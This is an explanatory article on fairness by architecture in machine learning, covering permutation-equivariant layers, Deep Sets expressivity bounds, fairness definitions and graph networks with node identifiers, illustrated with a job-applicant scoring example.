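# Fairness built into the architecture of AI systems: what it gives up in expressive power and what it guarantees

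## What does it mean to build fairness into a network's architecture?

Fairness by architecture means building a machine-learning model so that some piece of information cannot affect its decisions, such as a bidder's number in an auction, the place of an answer in a list of options, or a person's sex. Most work on fair machine learning measures or corrects an ordinary model's behaviour, whereas this approach restricts the model's form before training starts. The restriction provides a structural guarantee, meaning a property that holds for every setting of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers developed many of the methods for data with no natural order, such as clusters of galaxies, and only later applied them to fairness.

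### Three applicants in a list

Ada, Ben and Cleo apply for one job. The employer scores them with about the smallest neural network possible, a single layer that takes one number per applicant and returns one score per applicant. Ada has 4 points for experience, Ben 6 and Cleo 5, so the input is x = (4, 6, 5). After training, the layer computes:

- slot 1: 2x₁ − x₂ − x₃
- slot 2: −x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃
- slot 3: −x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃

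Ada scores −3, Ben 3 and Cleo 5, so Cleo gets the job. If the employer enters the same people in the order Ada, Cleo, Ben, the scores become −3, 0 and 9, and Ben gets the job, although nobody's experience has changed. This happens because the last line has a weight of 3 where the other two have a 2, which gives a bonus to whoever is entered last.

Real screening tools have the same defect. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) gave four large language models pairs of résumés, making one stronger than the other by removing required qualifications or adding preferred ones. All four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked it less than half the time when it came first. The study also tested lists of four résumés in all 24 orders. The strongest résumé was more likely to be picked the further down the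 list it appeared.

The employer could change the 3 to a 2 by hand, but the next round of training might change it again. Weight sharing is a lasting fix. The network stores one number for "own points" and one for "each rival's points", and uses them in every slot. With 2 and −1 as the shared numbers, Ada scores −3, Ben 3 and Cleo 0 in any order. Training can still change the two numbers to any values, but order will not affect the scores.

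Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017) proved in *Deep Sets* that, for a layer of this type, reordering the applicants reorders their scores in the same way exactly when the weight matrix has the form Θ = λI + γ(11ᵀ), where I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones. All the diagonal weights are then equal, and so are all the off-diagonal ones. In the example λ is 3 and γ is −1, so each score is three times the applicant's own points minus the total for the pool. This leaves two distinct weights instead of nine, and there would still be only two with a hundred applicants, instead of ten thousand.

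Sometimes the employer wants one answer about the whole pool, such as whether it is strong enough for them to stop advertising. The network then passes each applicant through the same function φ, adds the results and applies a second function ρ to the total, which gives f(X) = ρ(Σφ(x)). For example, φ could return 1 for anyone with at least 5 points and 0 otherwise, and ρ could return "yes" for a total of 2 or more. Ben and Cleo bring the total to 2 wherever they appear in the list, because addition gives the same total in any order.

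### The same idea in symbols

The general theory starts from a group, which is a collection of transformations that includes the one that does nothing, an inverse for every member, and the result of applying any two members in sequence. The six reorderings of three applicants form a group G. The notation g·x means the list x after the reordering g.

The orbit of x is the set of everything the group can turn it into, which *Learning Equivariant Functions via Quadratic Forms* (2025) writes as {g·x : g in G}. The orbit of (4, 6, 5) contains six lists, but the orbit of (4, 5, 5) contains only three because swapping the two fives changes nothing.

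A function f is invariant if f(g·x) = f(x) for every g and x. The check on the strength of the pool is invariant, so it has a single value on each orbit. A function is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every g and x, so permuting the inputs permutes the outputs in the same way. The repaired scoring layer is equivariant. When Ben and Cleo change places, x goes from (4, 6, 5) to (4, 5, 6) and the scores go from (−3, 3, 0) to (−3, 0, 3). Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the group's action leaves every output unchanged.

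Orbits also determine which weights a designer has to share. Reordering the applicants also moves the weights, because the weight from Ben's points to Cleo's score becomes the weight between whichever slots Ben and Cleo now occupy. Under all six reorderings, the nine weights form two orbits, one of three "own" weights and one of six "rival" weights. *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026) states the general rule, one free parameter per orbit, and applies it to a group of rotations.

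A deep network is equivariant if all its layers are, because a chain of equivariant functions is itself equivariant. *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Bollig and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact. Each layer in its network adds a function of an agent's own observations to a function of the average over all agents, much as the scoring layer combines an applicant's own points with the total.

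Suppose Ben and Cleo both have 5 points. Swapping them leaves the list unchanged, so their scores must stay the same. Equivariance also requires their scores to trade places, which is possible only if the scores are equal. An employer with one job to fill then has a tie that no amount of training can break.

### Three routes to a structural guarantee

The simplest approach is to leave the attribute a out of the model's input. A model that receives only x returns the same output for (x, 0) and (x, 1) whatever its weights are, so it is invariant under flipping a. Researchers call this blinding, or fairness through unawareness. The Alan Turing Institute's *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)* describes it as the most basic fairness intervention. It blocks direct use of the attribute, but proxies such as a postal code or the name of a college may still carry the same information.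 Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, judged unawareness ineffective for this reason.

Leaving something out works only if it is a separate field. Position, index and bidder number are part of how the data reach the network, so they call for the second route, tying the weights so that the label cannot matter. Training an ordinary network on symmetric data may not teach it the symmetry. Rahme, Jelassi and colleagues (2021) found in *A Permutation-Equivariant Neural Network Architecture For Auction Design* that auction networks trained that way still gave different revenues when the bids changed places.

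The third route, concept erasure, is for attributes that sit in neither a field nor a position. A model that reads a résumé turns the text into an internal representation, a long list of numbers, and the writer's sex may be recoverable from those numbers even if the text never states it. Concept erasure alters the representation so that the attribute can no longer be read from it. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), the early methods look for directions in the representation space that are associated with the attribute and project them out. The usual guarantee is linear guardedness, which means no linear predictor can recover the attribute better than a constant guess.

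This guarantee does not extend to nonlinear readouts. Suppose erasure leaves one number per person, and half of one group sits at −1 and half at +1, while everyone in the other group sits at 0. The group averages are equal, so a linear readout extracts nothing about group membership, but squaring the number separates the groups perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that guardedness holds on the data used to fit the eraser and may not carry over to new data. The invariance provided by the first two routes does not depend on data and holds for every possible input.

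### Why a penalty is not a guarantee

A common alternative leaves the architecture unchanged and adds a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that training minimises. In the hiring example, the penalty might reduce the stray weight from 3 to 2.1. The bonus for the last slot would be much smaller, but if Ben and Cleo both had 5 points, whoever was in it would still win.

Grupen, Selman and Lee (2021), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, implemented fairness in two ways for teams of simulated pursuers. One version gives all agents the same weights. The other lets the weights differ but penalises agents for acting differently in the same situation, with a coefficient that sets the strength of the penalty. A designer can use the coefficient to trade some fairness for performance, but this flexibility means that the second version does not guarantee fairness.

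*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) shows how far a penalty can fall short. The researchers trained models to predict employees' wages under ten fairness constraints. With penalty weights of 0.01 and 1, the models met one of the ten. With a weight of 10 they met nine, and with 100 they met all ten, but by then the prediction error had risen by more than a tenth. On synthetic data, the researchers chose the weight by checking the constraints on held-out examples, but the models still violated constraints on the test data. In one configuration there were eleven violations, seven with gaps seven times the permitted size and four with gaps more than fifteen times that size.

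Their own remedy is a final layer that moves a batch of predictions to the nearest batch that meets the constraints. Like the three routes above, this gives a hard guarantee, but here the guarantee covers the average results of groups. To enforce it, the layer needs data on who belongs to which group.

### Four meanings of "fair"

A guarantee of fairness needs a specific definition of fairness. Let A be the protected attribute, Y the true outcome (say, whether an applicant is qualified) and Ŷ the decision.

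Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates across groups: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). Equal error rates, which Hardt and colleagues call equalized odds, require that qualified people be accepted at the same rate in each group, and that the same hold for unqualified people.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines individual fairness, which requires treating similar people similarly. If d(x, y) measures how different two people x and y are for the task at hand, the probabilities of their outcomes may differ by at most d(x, y). *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) requires that the distribution of a person's decision would have been the same if their protected attribute, and everything it causes, had been different.

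These definitions can conflict, even in simple cases. For example, suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, with 60 qualified in group 0 and 30 in group 1. One employer accepts every qualified applicant and no one else. Another accepts 45 from each group, taking qualified applicants first.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| **Accept exactly the qualified** | | |
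| Accepted | 60 | 30 |
| Share of qualified accepted | 100% | 100% |
| Share of unqualified accepted | 0% | 0% |
| **Accept 45 from each group** | | |
| Accepted | 45 | 45 |
| Share of qualified accepted | 75% | 100% |
| Share of unqualified accepted | 0% | 21% |

The first employer makes no mistakes, so it satisfies equal error rates, but it violates demographic parity. The second satisfies demographic parity but turns away 15 qualified people from group 0 and accepts 15 unqualified people from group 1. Hardt and colleagues used this sort of case to argue against demographic parity. A defender can reply that the count of "qualified" people may reflect past discrimination, and the table doesn't show whether it does.

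Group averages can also look fair when a model scores equally qualified individuals very differently. When Roy and colleagues put Indian surnames on identical résumés, they found no statistically significant link between scores and surnames from the constitutionally protected castes and tribes. Yet one model gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 points and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78 for the same weakened résumé.

Invariance is a form of individual fairness in which any two inputs in the same orbit are at distance zero, so the network must treat them the same. It does not fix any group's acceptance rate or error rate.

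### Arbitrary labels and attributes with a history

An agent's index or an applicant's slot is an arbitrary label, since assigning a different one wouldn't change any facts about the parties. All six lists in the orbit of (4, 6, 5) describe the same three people.

If the employer also draws the order at random, the data are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same however the applicants are reordered. For example, p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₂, x₁, x₃). Because exchangeability is a property of the data and equivariance is a property of the network, either can hold without the other. If an employer lists applicants in order of arrival, the data may be far from exchangeable because keen applicants apply early, but the order still won't affect the output that a network with shared weights gives for each applicant.

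Sex, race and caste are harder to treat this way. Flipping a field in a record from "male" to "female" leaves the schooling, career and address unchanged, so the new record may describe nobody. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) goes further, arguing that social patterns such as who enters which field of study are part of what makes sex the category it is, so there is no separate trait to switch while those patterns stay fixed. On that view, the orbit of a person's record under "change of sex" is well defined as data but has almost no meaning as a statement about people. Counterfactual fairness tries to address this by letting the consequences of the attribute change too, but the result then depends on the causal model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of whether education is downstream of caste, which determines whether controlling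 for education removes discrimination or hides it.

Ignoring such attributes can do harm because they leave traces in other data. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. People of one race also like red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. A model that uses only car colour overcharges them. In a linear version of the example, a model that also uses race can subtract the part of the preference that is unrelated to driving, which makes it counterfactually fair. A slot number drawn at random leaves no traces in other data, so a model that ignores it has nothing to correct for.

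The literature does not always distinguish the two cases. Grupen and colleagues list both an agent's identity and its membership of a minority group as "sensitive variables". Their proof assumes that the agents are identical in everything that affects performance and that their positions are exchangeable. In their experiments, the sensitive variable is only an identification number. The assumptions are reasonable for identification numbers, but they exclude most of what makes fairness difficult to achieve for minorities in a labour market.

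Building fairness into an architecture therefore raises two questions. The first is what the system loses. Order of arrival or a bidder's number sometimes does affect the right answer, and a network that cannot respond to it will then be wrong. The second is what the guarantee covers. It ensures that a function's output stays the same when a label in its input changes. How far that ensures fair treatment of people depends on whether the label was arbitrary.

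## Which functions can a network compute if it ignores the order of its inputs?

A network that ignores the order of its inputs cannot compute any function that depends on that order. For example, suppose a list gives each person's strength, and the question is whether the first person is also the strongest. The answer is no for (4, 6, 5) and yes for (6, 4, 5), but the network must return the same answer for both. A larger network or more training cannot change this.

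The other shortfall comes from the particular architecture, and a designer can fix it by choosing a better network. For example, the product of everyone's points is the same in any order, so symmetry doesn't rule it out, but a network with too few layers, or layers that are too narrow, may be unable to compute it. A family of networks is universal if it doesn't have this shortfall, meaning that for every continuous symmetric function and every tolerance, some network in the family approximates the function within that tolerance on all inputs in a bounded range.

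Similar limits apply when the network gives each applicant their own score. Equivariance lets Ada's score depend on her own points and her rivals' points, but not on which rival has which points.

### Why a sum can be enough

Zaheer and colleagues proved that every continuous symmetric function of a fixed number of numerical inputs can take the Deep Sets form, f(X) = ρ(Σφ(x)), even though ρ receives only a total. In their proof, φ returns several powers of each input instead of one value.

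With two numbers, φ(x) = (x, x²) is enough. The network adds these up to get p₁ = x₁ + x₂ and p₂ = x₁² + x₂², and then ρ can compute:

- the product, (p₁² − p₂)/2
- the maximum, (p₁ + √(2p₂ − p₁²))/2

The first formula comes from expanding (x₁ + x₂)². The second works because 2p₂ − p₁² equals (x₁ − x₂)², so its square root is the gap between the numbers, and adding the gap to the total and halving the result gives the larger number. Ben has 6 points and Cleo 5, so p₁ = 11 and p₂ = 61. The product is (121 − 61)/2 = 30, the gap is √(122 − 121) = 1 and the maximum is (11 + 1)/2 = 6. Subtracting the gap instead of adding it gives 5. Both numbers can therefore be recovered from the two sums, but not which is Ben's and which is Cleo's.

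For M numbers, φ returns the powers x, x², …, xᴹ, and the proof has three steps.

1. The M power sums fix the coefficients of the polynomial (t − x₁)(t − x₂)…(t − x_M), by a set of identities called the Newton–Girard formulas. For Ada, Ben and Cleo, the power sums are 15, 77 and 405, and the polynomial is t³ − 15t² + 74t − 120.
2. A polynomial fixes its roots. Here they are 4, 5 and 6, the three applicants' points without their names.
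3. The roots change continuously when the coefficients do. So ρ can be the continuous function that recovers the numbers and then applies f to them.

The features in φ are the same for every target f, so only ρ depends on f. The theorem shows that a suitable ρ exists, but it doesn't bound how complicated ρ is or show that training will find it. Using powers as features is also impractical for long lists. When points lie between 0 and 1, high powers can be too small to affect a sum in ordinary computer arithmetic. The thousandth power of 0.9, for example, is about 10⁻⁴⁶. In practice, φ is a network that learns its own features.

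### How wide the sum has to be

The power-sum proof uses as many sums as there are applicants, but Zaheer and colleagues also proved a result that seems to need only one. If the possible items can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, φ can map item number c to 4⁻ᶜ. Each set of distinct items then has a different total, and ρ can recover the members from the total's base-4 digits.

Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, objected that this construction is highly discontinuous, whereas neural networks with the usual activation functions compute continuous functions. They later gave the example of 256-by-256-pixel greyscale images. There are so many possible images that, for most of them, adding the image to a set would change the total by too little for any real computer to detect.

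If φ and ρ are continuous, the sum provably needs at least M dimensions to represent every continuous symmetric function of M numbers. M dimensions are also enough, including for lists of fewer than M numbers.

The proof of the lower bound uses the maximum. Suppose a Deep Sets network returns the exact maximum of every list of up to M numbers, and two lists of equal length have the same sum of features. Since ρ receives only the sum, the lists must have the same maximum. Removing that number from both lists subtracts the same features from both sums, so the shorter lists also have equal sums and the same maximum. Repeating this shows that the lists are identical apart from order, so the sum determines every number in the list. But lists of M numbers in increasing order fill an M-dimensional region, and a continuous map from such a region into fewer dimensions always sends two different points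 to the same value. The sum must therefore have at least M dimensions.

Not every function needs that many dimensions. The total of everyone's points needs only one, as does the mean for a fixed number of applicants. Wagstaff and colleagues trained networks on the median, which is harder. They made φ and ρ large, with 1,000 units per hidden layer, so that the width of the sum would be the bottleneck. They drew the lists from uniform, Gaussian and Gamma distributions, and averaged the results over 500 training runs for each setting.

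The error fell as the sum became wider, then levelled off. The width at which it levelled off grew roughly in line with the length of the list, as the theorem would suggest, but it was always smaller than the length. The researchers' explanation is that the networks learned to estimate the median of typical lists rather than to compute it. They tested this on a network with 500 inputs and a sum of 100 dimensions:

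| Input | True median | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ones | 1 | 0.933 |
| 200 ones and 300 zeros | 0 | 0.413 |
| Evenly spaced from 0.002 to 1 | About 0.5 | 0.5006 |

The second output is close to the list's mean, 0.4. An employer who used such a network on a pool split between very strong and very weak applicants could get a badly wrong median, and reordering the applicants would not change the error.

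### Does approximation need less room?

The 2019 theorem concerns exact representation, but in practice a close approximation is usually enough, and one dimension is sufficient to approximate the maximum closely. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2021) does this with φ(x) = eᵃˣ and ρ(y) = (log y)/a. The result is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most (log M)/a, so increasing a makes the error as small as desired. With a = 10, the result for the three applicants is about 6.000005 instead of 6.

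Other functions remain out of reach. One example is the gap between two numbers that lie between −1 and 1, when the sum has only one dimension. Because φ is continuous, it takes the value halfway between φ(−1) and φ(1) at some point s. The lists (−1, 1) and (s, s) then have the same sum, so the network gives them the same output, although their gaps are 2 and 0. That output must be wrong by at least 1 for one of the lists, so the network's worst-case error is no smaller than that of a network that always returns 1.

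The maximum can still be approximated despite the same collision. With φ(x) = eᵃˣ and a = 10, the point s is about 0.93, so the two lists with equal sums have maxima of 1 and 0.93. As a grows, s moves closer to 1 and the difference between the maxima approaches zero.

Wagstaff and colleagues proved that this problem occurs at every length. Their target function sorts the numbers from largest to smallest, then adds the first, subtracts the second, adds the third and so on. If the sum has even one dimension too few, the worst-case error is at least as large as that of always outputting the best constant. The function is continuous, and a network that first sorts the numbers can compute it with a single linear layer, so the difficulty comes from the bottleneck.

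### Items with several features

Real applicants are described by more than one number. Suppose Ada has 4 points for experience and 9 on a test, and Ben has 6 and 2. Separate power sums for experience and test scores determine the values in each column, but not which values belong to the same applicant. The sums would be the same if Ada had scored 2 on the test and Ben 9, but in that pool Ben would be better than Ada on both counts.

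An older remedy sums each mixed product of features, up to a certain degree, over all applicants. This keeps track of which features belong to the same applicant but requires many sums. For n applicants with d features each, the number is the binomial coefficient C(n + d, n) minus 1. With ten features each, that is 184,755 sums for ten applicants and about 3 × 10²³ for a thousand.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-Dimensional Features*, instead used a φ that applies an exponential to weighted combinations of the features. In the example, adding experience to test score gives 13 and 8 for the real pool but 6 and 15 for the swapped one, so the sums of the exponentials differ. They proved that n⁴d² dimensions are enough with this kind of φ. For ten applicants with ten features, this bound is a million, which is larger than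 the older count. For a thousand applicants it is 10¹⁴, which is far smaller than the older count but still too large to be useful for designing a network.

Much tighter bounds now exist. Sved, Nambiar and Siegel (2026), in *Embedding Dimension Lower Bounds for Universality of Deep Sets and Janossy Pooling*, credit Dym and Gortler with showing that 2dn + 1 dimensions suffice. They prove a lower bound of d(n − 1), the first that grows with the number of features. For large pools, the necessary width of a Deep Sets network is therefore known to within a factor of a little over two.

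One step in their proof also matters for fairness. They place each item in its own non-overlapping region of the feature space. A symmetric function can then treat the items as if they were numbered, because each item's region identifies it. Similarly, if every applicant on a list came from a different city and the features included the city, a network that ignores list order could still learn a separate rule for each applicant.

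### Comparing items before adding

In Deep Sets, φ processes each applicant separately, so ρ must compute any interaction between applicants from the sum. Janossy pooling lets φ process several applicants at a time. In its fullest form, it applies an ordinary, order-sensitive network to every ordering of the list and averages the results. Like a sum, this average doesn't depend on the list's original order. The method is also universal with a one-dimensional sum, since φ can be the target function itself.

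Averaging over every ordering requires running the network once per ordering, which is 24 times for four résumés and 3,628,800 times for ten. Averaging over a random sample of orderings can reduce this work, but the output is then only approximately invariant, so the employer gives up the structural guarantee.

Another option is to apply φ to every ordered group of k items. With k = 1 this is Deep Sets. With k = 2 there are 90 ordered pairs among ten applicants and 999,000 among a thousand. Wagstaff and colleagues illustrate the benefit of using pairs with ingredients for a meal. A function of pairs can account for the clash between garlic and vanilla, which a function applied to one ingredient at a time cannot. Self-attention, the core mechanism of transformer models, is closely related because it compares items two at a time and uses the results as weights in a sum.

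Summing over pairs of inputs may allow a narrower sum, but nobody knows how much narrower. For groups of k inputs, Sved and colleagues proved a lower bound on the width that grows like the k-th root of d(n − k), the first non-trivial lower bound for k above 1. The best known upper bound is still the one for Deep Sets. The table shows the possible range of the smallest sufficient width.

| | 10 parties | 1,000 parties |
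|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets, one number per party | exactly 10 | exactly 1,000 |
| Deep Sets, ten numbers per party | 90 to 201 | 9,990 to 20,001 |
| Pairs (k = 2), ten numbers per party | 5 to 201 | 51 to 20,001 |

### Telling inputs apart is not enough

Researchers often judge a symmetric architecture by its separation power, meaning which pairs of inputs it can map to different outputs. If every network in a family gives two inputs the same output, the family cannot approximate a function that distinguishes them. Many standard graph networks lack the separation power needed for universality. For lists of numbers, separation is easy to achieve but doesn't ensure universality.

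*On Universality Classes of Equivariant Networks* (Pacini, Santin and colleagues, 2025) proves this for shallow versions of PointNet, a design for three-dimensional point clouds. These networks have one hidden layer, with the shared weights of the hiring example, and add up the results without processing that total further. Their output has the form F(x₁, s) + F(x₂, s) + … + F(xₙ, s), where s is the sum of everyone's points. With a suitable F, a network of this form can approximate any power sum, and the power sums determine the list except for its order. So for any two lists that are not reorderings of each other, some network of this form gives them different outputs.

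Now add a fourth applicant, Dan, and let the target be the product of all four applicants' points. Consider four possible transfers of one point:

- from Dan to Ben, which leaves Ada's points and the total unchanged
- from Dan to Cleo, which leaves Ben's points and the total unchanged
- from Ben to Dan, which leaves Cleo's points and the total unchanged
- from Ben to Ada, which leaves Dan's points and the total unchanged

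Each of the four transfers can be made or not, which gives 16 lists. Suppose we add the network's outputs for the lists with an even number of transfers and subtract its outputs for the others. Ada's term, F(x₁, s), is the same with or without the first transfer, so each of its values is added as often as it is subtracted, and the term cancels. The other three terms cancel in the same way, each through the transfer that leaves its applicant unchanged. The result is therefore 0 for every network in the family, but 2 for the true product. Because this difference of 2 is spread over 16 lists, the network must be wrong by at least 1/8 on at least one of them, whatever its weights and however wide its hidden layer.

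Pacini and colleagues make this argument using derivatives instead of whole points, and it covers every list of more than three numbers. They also state the result for the product of three numbers, but it doesn't hold there, because F(x, s) = s³/18 − sx²/2 + x³/3 gives the product exactly. The shallow family still isn't universal for three numbers, because it cannot approximate the square of the product.

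The paper also compares this family with two others that have the same separation power. In one, F depends only on x, so the hidden layer ignores the total and the family can compute even less. For example, it cannot approximate the n-th power of the total. In the other, the hidden layer has a unit for every ordering of the list. This family is universal, but ten applicants need 3,628,800 units for each feature the layer computes.

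A repair that takes less computation is to process the total after adding, as ρ does in Deep Sets. The product of four numbers contains the term p₂², the square of a sum, and the shallow network has no step that can square a sum after computing it. Pacini, Petrache and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Universality of Deep Equivariant Networks* that adding fully connected layers after the sum always solves this problem for invariant networks. With these layers, the networks can approximate every continuous function that gives equal outputs for inputs that no network in the original family can tell apart.

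For networks that return one score per applicant, Pacini and colleagues examine which inputs each score can distinguish on its own, which they call entry-wise separation. Checking only the output as a whole can miss limits on what a network can compute. Suppose a network scores each applicant from their own points alone, as (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)). The full list of scores can distinguish any two lists of points, since f could return the points unchanged. But Ada's score cannot depend on the other applicants' points, so the network cannot compute how far she is above the pool's average, even with more layers of the same kind. Pacini and colleagues proved that repeating the output layer enough times lets a network approximate every continuous function compatible with its entry-wise separation. After some finite depth, further layers add nothing to what the family can approximate.

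Segol and Lipman had already proved in 2020 that networks with the shared weights of the hiring example can approximate every continuous equivariant function with three layers. These theorems do not show how fast the error falls as the network widens or whether training finds the right weights.

### Ten parties or a thousand

For ten parties, the architecture need not rule out any function that symmetry allows. If each party supplies one number, a ten-dimensional sum followed by a sufficiently large ρ is enough, and comparing all 90 ordered pairs also takes little computation. Sorting the numbers and passing them to an ordinary network is simpler. This method is exactly invariant, and it has no bottleneck because the sorted list contains everything a symmetric function could use. Sorting works less well when each party has several features. If the network sorts by experience and two applicants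 have nearly equal experience, a tiny change can swap their places, and the output may jump.

With a thousand parties, the choice depends more on the target function. A mean or an approximate maximum still needs only one dimension. To guarantee that Deep Sets can represent every continuous symmetric function of ten features per party, a designer needs a sum of at least 9,990 dimensions, while pairwise comparison evaluates φ 999,000 times for each decision. The median experiment suggests that a narrower sum will often do well on typical data. It also shows that errors may appear only on unusual pools, so a designer who uses a narrower sum should test it on such pools.

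The number of parties may also change after training. Because the weights are shared, the same network can run on any number of parties, and this can work well when the target is simple. Zaheer and colleagues trained Deep Sets to add up at most ten digits and tested it on up to a hundred. It was more accurate than two kinds of recurrent network, which read the digits in sequence. When the digits were images, small mistakes accumulated. With an error rate of about 1% per image, a set of 50 has a 40% chance of containing at least one misread digit.

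The bounds above all assume a maximum list length, chosen in advance. *Any-Dimensional Invariant Universality* (2026) drops this assumption and considers whether one model can be continuous and universal for sets of every size. The standard architectures it examines are either discontinuous or not universal, but mild changes to Deep Sets restore both properties. An employer who trains a standard model on pools of ten applications and then receives a thousand keeps the guarantee about order, but has no similar guarantee about accuracy.

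## What do graph networks lose when nodes have no identities?

A graph network takes as input a set of parties, called nodes, and the links between them, such as which applicants have worked together. When the nodes have no identifiers, the usual kind of graph network cannot compute some facts about the links, including some that stay the same however the nodes are numbered.

Suppose six applicants have each worked with two of the others. The employer wants to know whether Ada's two former colleagues have also worked with each other, because then their references may not be independent. Consider two possible pools:

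- **Ring:** Ada has worked with Ben, Ben with Cleo, Cleo with Dan, Dan with Eve, Eve with Finn, and Finn with Ada.
- **Two triangles:** Ada, Ben and Cleo have all worked with one another, and so have Dan, Eve and Finn.

The answer for Ada is no in the ring and yes in the triangles. It doesn't depend on how the people are numbered, so the shortfall comes from the architecture rather than from symmetry.

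### Message passing between identical nodes

Sato (2020), in *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks*, sets out the standard design, message passing. Each node v stores a list of numbers h(v), which starts as its own features. Each layer then replaces it with

update(h(v), aggregate{h(u) : u is a neighbour of v}).

The aggregate function ignores the order of the neighbours but counts repeats, as a sum does. Every node uses the same two functions, so the network is equivariant. To produce an answer about the whole graph, a final function combines all the nodes' lists, again ignoring their order.

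Suppose all six applicants have 5 points, and each layer adds the neighbours' values to the node's own. In both pools, everyone has 15 after one layer, 45 after two and 135 after three. Other functions would give different numbers but still leave everyone tied, because each node combines its own value with two identical values from its neighbours. Ada therefore gets the same answer in both pools, which is wrong in one of them.

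### The Weisfeiler-Leman colouring test

A procedure that Weisfeiler and Leman published in 1968 shows how far this problem extends. It gives nodes with the same features the same starting colour. In each round, it recolours every node, giving two nodes the same new colour exactly when they had the same old colour and their neighbours had the same collection of old colours. It stops when a round no longer separates any nodes that shared a colour. If two graphs end up with different colour counts, they are different graphs, but if the counts match, the graphs may or may not be the same.

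Here is the test on the two pools, and on a line of six people made by removing the link between Finn and Ada:

| | Line | Ring | Two triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 white | 6 white | 6 white |
| Round 1 | 2 red, 4 blue | 6 blue | 6 blue |
| Round 2 | 2 orange, 2 purple, 2 green | 6 green | 6 green |

In round 1, the two ends of the line turn red because each has one white neighbour, and everyone else turns blue because they have two. In round 2, Ben turns purple because he has a red neighbour and a blue one, while Cleo turns green because both her neighbours are blue. In the ring and the triangles, every node has two neighbours of its own colour in every round, so all the nodes continue to match.

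A message-passing network can give two nodes different outputs only if the test gives them different colours. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) adds that networks reach this limit if their functions never map two different inputs to the same value. The test therefore describes which nodes the best networks of this kind can tell apart.

How much this matters depends on the graphs. Sato explains that the test fails on any two graphs with the same number of nodes if every node in both graphs has the same number of links. Two real molecules, decaprismane and dodecahedrane, form such a pair. But the test distinguishes all trees (connected graphs without cycles), and its chance of failing on two random graphs approaches zero as they grow. Features that differ between nodes also help. If everyone in the pool has a different number of points, the points serve as identifiers.

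Some larger anonymous networks can detect triangles. One design stores a list of numbers for every set of three nodes instead of for every node, but a graph with a thousand nodes then needs about 166 million lists. Another design stores a list for every ordered pair of nodes, which takes about a million lists for the same graph. For any fixed set size, these networks still cannot distinguish some pairs of different graphs.

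### What identifiers add

If we number the applicants from 1 to 6, starting with Ada, each node can send its number to its neighbours. In the ring, Ada's list of neighbours is {2, 6}, Ben's is {1, 3} and Finn's is {1, 5}. Ada's list shares no number with Ben's or Finn's. In the triangles, Ada's list is {2, 3} and Ben's is {1, 3}. Both contain 3, so Ada and Ben share a colleague and Ada is in a triangle. Any six different numbers would give the same result, since only the matches count.

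Graph networks can be universal for graphs of a fixed size if their nodes have identifiers. *Universality and Approximation Rates of Graph Neural Networks with Random Features* (Gonon, Meyer-Brandis and Weber, 2026) proves this for a broad class of message-passing networks. The identifiers can be fixed or random numbers, as long as they are very likely to differ. The networks can then approximate any measurable symmetric function as closely as desired, with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

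Numbering people gives up part of the structural guarantee. The network still ignores the order of the list if everyone keeps their number, but its output may change if the employer assigns the numbers differently. Nothing in the weights prevents it from giving higher scores to people with low numbers.

Averaging the output over every way of assigning the numbers would restore the guarantee, but as with Janossy pooling, the number of runs soon becomes impractical. Drawing random identifiers for each run takes less computation. Everyone then has the same chances before the draw, and the average over all draws is invariant, but the result of a single run may still depend on the draw. Gonon and colleagues suggest averaging several runs, which reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it.

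### What networks do with random identifiers in practice

Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Invariance to Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks* that graph networks often don't learn to ignore the values of node identifiers, even when new identifiers are drawn throughout training. They trained three architectures on a citation network and three sets of molecules, with 64 random numbers per node as the identifier. After each pass through the training data, they redrew the identifiers 10,000 times per example and measured how often the network gave its most common answer. They call this share the invariance ratio, which is 1 when the answer never changes.

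In most cases the ratio fell during training. In another experiment, one architecture had to predict whether molecules cross the blood–brain barrier, and its ratio on test molecules averaged 0.53. The lowest possible ratio for a yes-or-no question is 0.5, so the random numbers influenced its answers almost as much as they could.

Adding random identifiers also made another architecture, GraphConv, less accurate at predicting whether molecules inhibit HIV. Its score fell from 70 to 56, on a scale where guessing gives 50.

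As a remedy, the researchers run the network on each graph with two sets of identifiers during training and penalise differences between the outputs of the last graph layer. They tested the penalty on the triangle question, using artificial graphs of 100 nodes. The table shows the results for GraphConv.

| | Accuracy on similar graphs | Accuracy on denser graphs | Invariance ratio on test graphs |
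|---|---|---|---|
| No identifiers | 75% | 54% | 1 by construction |
| Random identifiers | 75% | 57% | 0.93 |
| Random identifiers with penalty | 88% | 78% | 1.00 |

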